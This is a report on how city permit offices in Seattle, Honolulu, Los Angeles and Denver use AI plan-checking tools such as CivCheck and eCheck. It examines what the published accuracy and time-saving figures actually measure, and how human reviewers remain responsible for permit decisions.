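Vendors don't always announce changes, so the firm should also examine a few passes on every project. A sample of 20 will probably reveal a serious fault but miss a gradual decline. It has about an 83 per cent chance of revealing a problem if *q* has jumped to 10 per cent, but only about 29 per cent if *q* has risen to 2 per cent.

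### What permit offices have done

City permit offices provide the best-documented examples of AI compliance checking in regular use. Most give the tool to applicants, who can correct their plans before the official review.

| Place | What the tool does | Who decides | What the sources report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | CivCheck ran 34 checks of completeness and 67 of compliance in a trial | City reviewers | Agreement with reviewers, and estimates of time saved |
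| Honolulu | CivCheck screens most residential projects before submission | City reviewers | Review cycles, corrections and days for 36 projects |
| Los Angeles | Archistar's eCheck screens plans for homes lost in the 2025 fires | City and county reviewers | Vendor's claims about time saved |
| Denver | CivCheck screens applications before submission | City reviewers | Targets |

None of the four has handed the decision on a permit to the software.

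### Where Seattle's 87 and 92 per cent come from

Seattle's full pilot report shows that the two percentages measure different things, but Sequeira's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* and the City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026) present both as accuracy.

The 87 per cent comes from 29 applications that had already passed intake, the stage at which staff make sure an application is complete. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejecting earlier versions. Of these, 35 concerned checks that CivCheck was not set up to run in the trial. The tool found 48 of the other 55, or 87 per cent. This figure is recall on the checks in the trial, not accuracy. The tool found 53 per cent of all 90 reasons.

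CivCheck also flagged four applications for lacking a topographic survey, which the reviewers hadn't required. One project was on a steep site, where the rules normally call for a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. The staff consulted the geotechnical team and waived the requirement. CivCheck had applied the written rule correctly, but deciding whether this project needed a survey took judgment.

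The 92 per cent comes from 1,262 zoning, building and structural checks on 57 applications. Reviewers first did their normal review and then looked at CivCheck's verdicts. They gave feedback on 86 of these, and the city treated their silence on the other 1,176 as agreement. A separate comparison with the reviewers' final decisions gave:

| Result | Share of checks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
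| CivCheck and the reviewer agreed | 91.7% | 1,157 |
| CivCheck passed the item but the reviewer required a correction | 6.4% | 81 |
| CivCheck failed the item but the reviewer approved it | 1.9% | 24 |

In the report, a pass counts as the positive result, so the "false positives" in the second row are misses, which a reader could easily mistake for false alarms.

The 81 missed corrections are 6.4 per cent of all 1,262 checks. There can't be more passes than checks, so *q*, the share of passes that missed a correction, was at least 6.4 per cent, about six times the average in the clinic example. With the same $6 examination and 85 per cent detection, the break-even cost of a miss is at most about $110. At that miss rate, an engineer should examine almost every pass, even though the tool is "92 per cent accurate".

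This *q* may overstate the danger somewhat, because reviewers also require corrections for missing information. But reviewers who scanned CivCheck's verdicts quickly may not have commented on every mistake.

### Why partial coverage saves little time

The City of Seattle concluded that coverage, the share of all corrections that the tool can detect, matters as much as accuracy. Each review cycle takes about a month, and applicants avoid a cycle only if the tool finds every correction that reviewers would have requested in it. If an application has three faults and the tool has an independent 53 per cent chance of catching each one, it catches all three only 15 per cent of the time. If the chance rises to 87 per cent, it catches all three 66 per cent of the time.

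The City of Seattle projected that the tool would cut the median time to pass intake from 54.5 days to 29 with the checks in the trial, or to 8 if it covered everything. It projected that the full plan review would drop from 161 days to 146 or 117, depending on how many reviews the tool made unnecessary. These projections assume that applicants fix every fault the tool finds, but no applicant used the working tool during the trial, because CivCheck's employees uploaded the applications.

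Coverage is easier to achieve when checking for completeness than when checking compliance with thousands of code requirements, so the city's proposed pilot leaves compliance out.

### Honolulu's results and its backlog

Since 1 September 2026, Honolulu has required applicants for most residential construction and alteration projects to use CivCheck first. According to the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1*, the department rejects eligible applications that skip this step. CivCheck does not replace the official review or guarantee a permit.

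The department's main evidence comes from a performance report by Clariti, the company that owns CivCheck. Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *City earns national AI 50 award for innovative permit review technology* gives these averages for the first quarter of 2026:

| | 17 projects without CivCheck | 19 projects with CivCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Review cycles | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Corrections | 23.5 | 7.7 |
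| Days to a decision | 73 | 32.5 |

The differences are large, but the sample is small, and because the tool was optional at the time, better-prepared applicants may have been more likely to use it. The official clock also starts only after an application leaves CivCheck, according to Civil Beat's *Honolulu Building Permits Moving Faster For Homes, Slower For Businesses* (2026). The 32.5 days therefore exclude the time applicants spent correcting their plans in the tool, so part of the saving may come from shifting work from the city to applicants.

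The department's earlier claim that a trial in late 2025 had cut prescreening delays by 71 per cent is weaker still, because Civil Beat could not verify it. The department also said that about two dozen selected projects took 32.5 days instead of 70, a reduction of 54 per cent. Other published figures include roughly 60 per cent in StateScoop's *Honolulu planning office uses ‘TurboTax-like’ AI tool to help applicants reduce mistakes* and 70 per cent on Clariti's website.

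Other reforms make it hard to isolate CivCheck's effect across the city. According to the Lincoln Institute, an earlier bot and a simpler process had already helped cut the prescreening wait from six months to two or three days. The city also launched a new permitting platform, HNL Build, in August 2025. In the following months, the median wait for a new building permit fell from four months to two and a half, but Civil Beat found that the wait for commercial permits rose from 85 days to about four months.

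Critics point to the permit backlog. Hawaii Public Radio's *Honolulu building permit backlog grows despite AI processing tools* (2026) reports that 9,252 permits were in the system in September. Since the launch of HNL Build, applications had risen by 34 per cent, but the number of permits issued had risen by only 5 per cent. Council member Tyler Dos Santos-Tam concluded that the backlog was growing. Residential permits issued in 2026 had taken an average of 218 days from application.

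The department replied that the backlog includes dormant applications, more than 2,000 of which had been idle for over a year. It also includes commercial work, which CivCheck doesn't yet screen. So the backlog can't show that the tool failed on the projects it screened, but it undermines any claim that the tool has solved Honolulu's permit delays.

None of these figures measures missed errors. Fewer corrections could mean that the plans improved, or that reviewers looked less carefully at plans with a CivCheck watermark. To find out, the city could give reviewers a random sample of the screened plans to check, without revealing that applicants had used the tool.

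### Los Angeles and the people behind the software

LA County (2025) launched its eCheck pilot to check zoning rules for single-family homes damaged in the Eaton and Palisades fires. The City of Los Angeles also offered the tool, and the Los Angeles Mayor's Office said applicants in the test phase could still use the ordinary process instead.

By January 2026, the tool also covered some building rules, such as room sizes, smoke alarms and stairways, according to LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026). It could not check structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. An applicant attaches the tool's report to the application, and a planner reviews it. The presentation includes a question about how the county checks the tool's accuracy, but no figures.

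Archistar, the Australian company behind eCheck, claims in the same presentation that its software can cut a 12-month process to less than one or two months, and that some cities, which it doesn't name, allow fully automated approval. In Los Angeles, the process relied on people even before a plan reached the county. Gordon (2025), writing for the company, says that its local team reviews every plan, and Archistar warned early users that results might take up to 10 business days. Measuring eCheck's accuracy in Los Angeles therefore wouldn't show how accurate the software is without those reviewers.

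### Denver's target

Denver approved a five-year contract for CivCheck, worth about $4.6 million, in March 2026. The city aims to accept 80 per cent of projects on the first round, up from 37 per cent in 2025, but there seem to be no published results yet. Clariti's *City of Denver Selects CivCheck to Improve Permitting Efficiency* confirms that the city's professionals still approve permits and interpret the code.

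The baseline is also uncertain. Denver7's *Denver could turn to artificial intelligence for faster building permitting* notes that the 37 per cent figure covers the whole year and predates the more focused approach of the city's new permitting office. Robert Peek, who is responsible for the project, later told Route Fifty that roughly 30 per cent of reviews won approval on the first round (*Denver launches AI platform to boost permitting efficiency and housing development*, 2026). Denver needs to choose one definition and one baseline before it can measure any improvement.

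Peek also told a council committee that results in several other cities included "99% alignment with reviewer expectations", according to Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract* (2026). The article doesn't explain how this was measured. Seattle, which the article lists as a user of such tools, recorded 91.7 per cent.

Council member Flor Alvidrez cast the only vote against the contract. According to Sequeira, she was concerned that AI systems are inaccurate, and local architects and developers had told her that AI might not be ready for complex zoning codes and unusual sites. Peek said, in response to the risk of mistakes, that people would still review the final plans. Their review protects the public only if they examine the plans as carefully as before, which may be difficult if the city also expects the tool to save them time.

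Denver plans to track the number of review cycles and the share of projects accepted in the first round. Both measures would improve if reviewers began to overlook violations, so the city should also have a second reviewer recheck a random sample of accepted plans without seeing CivCheck's report.
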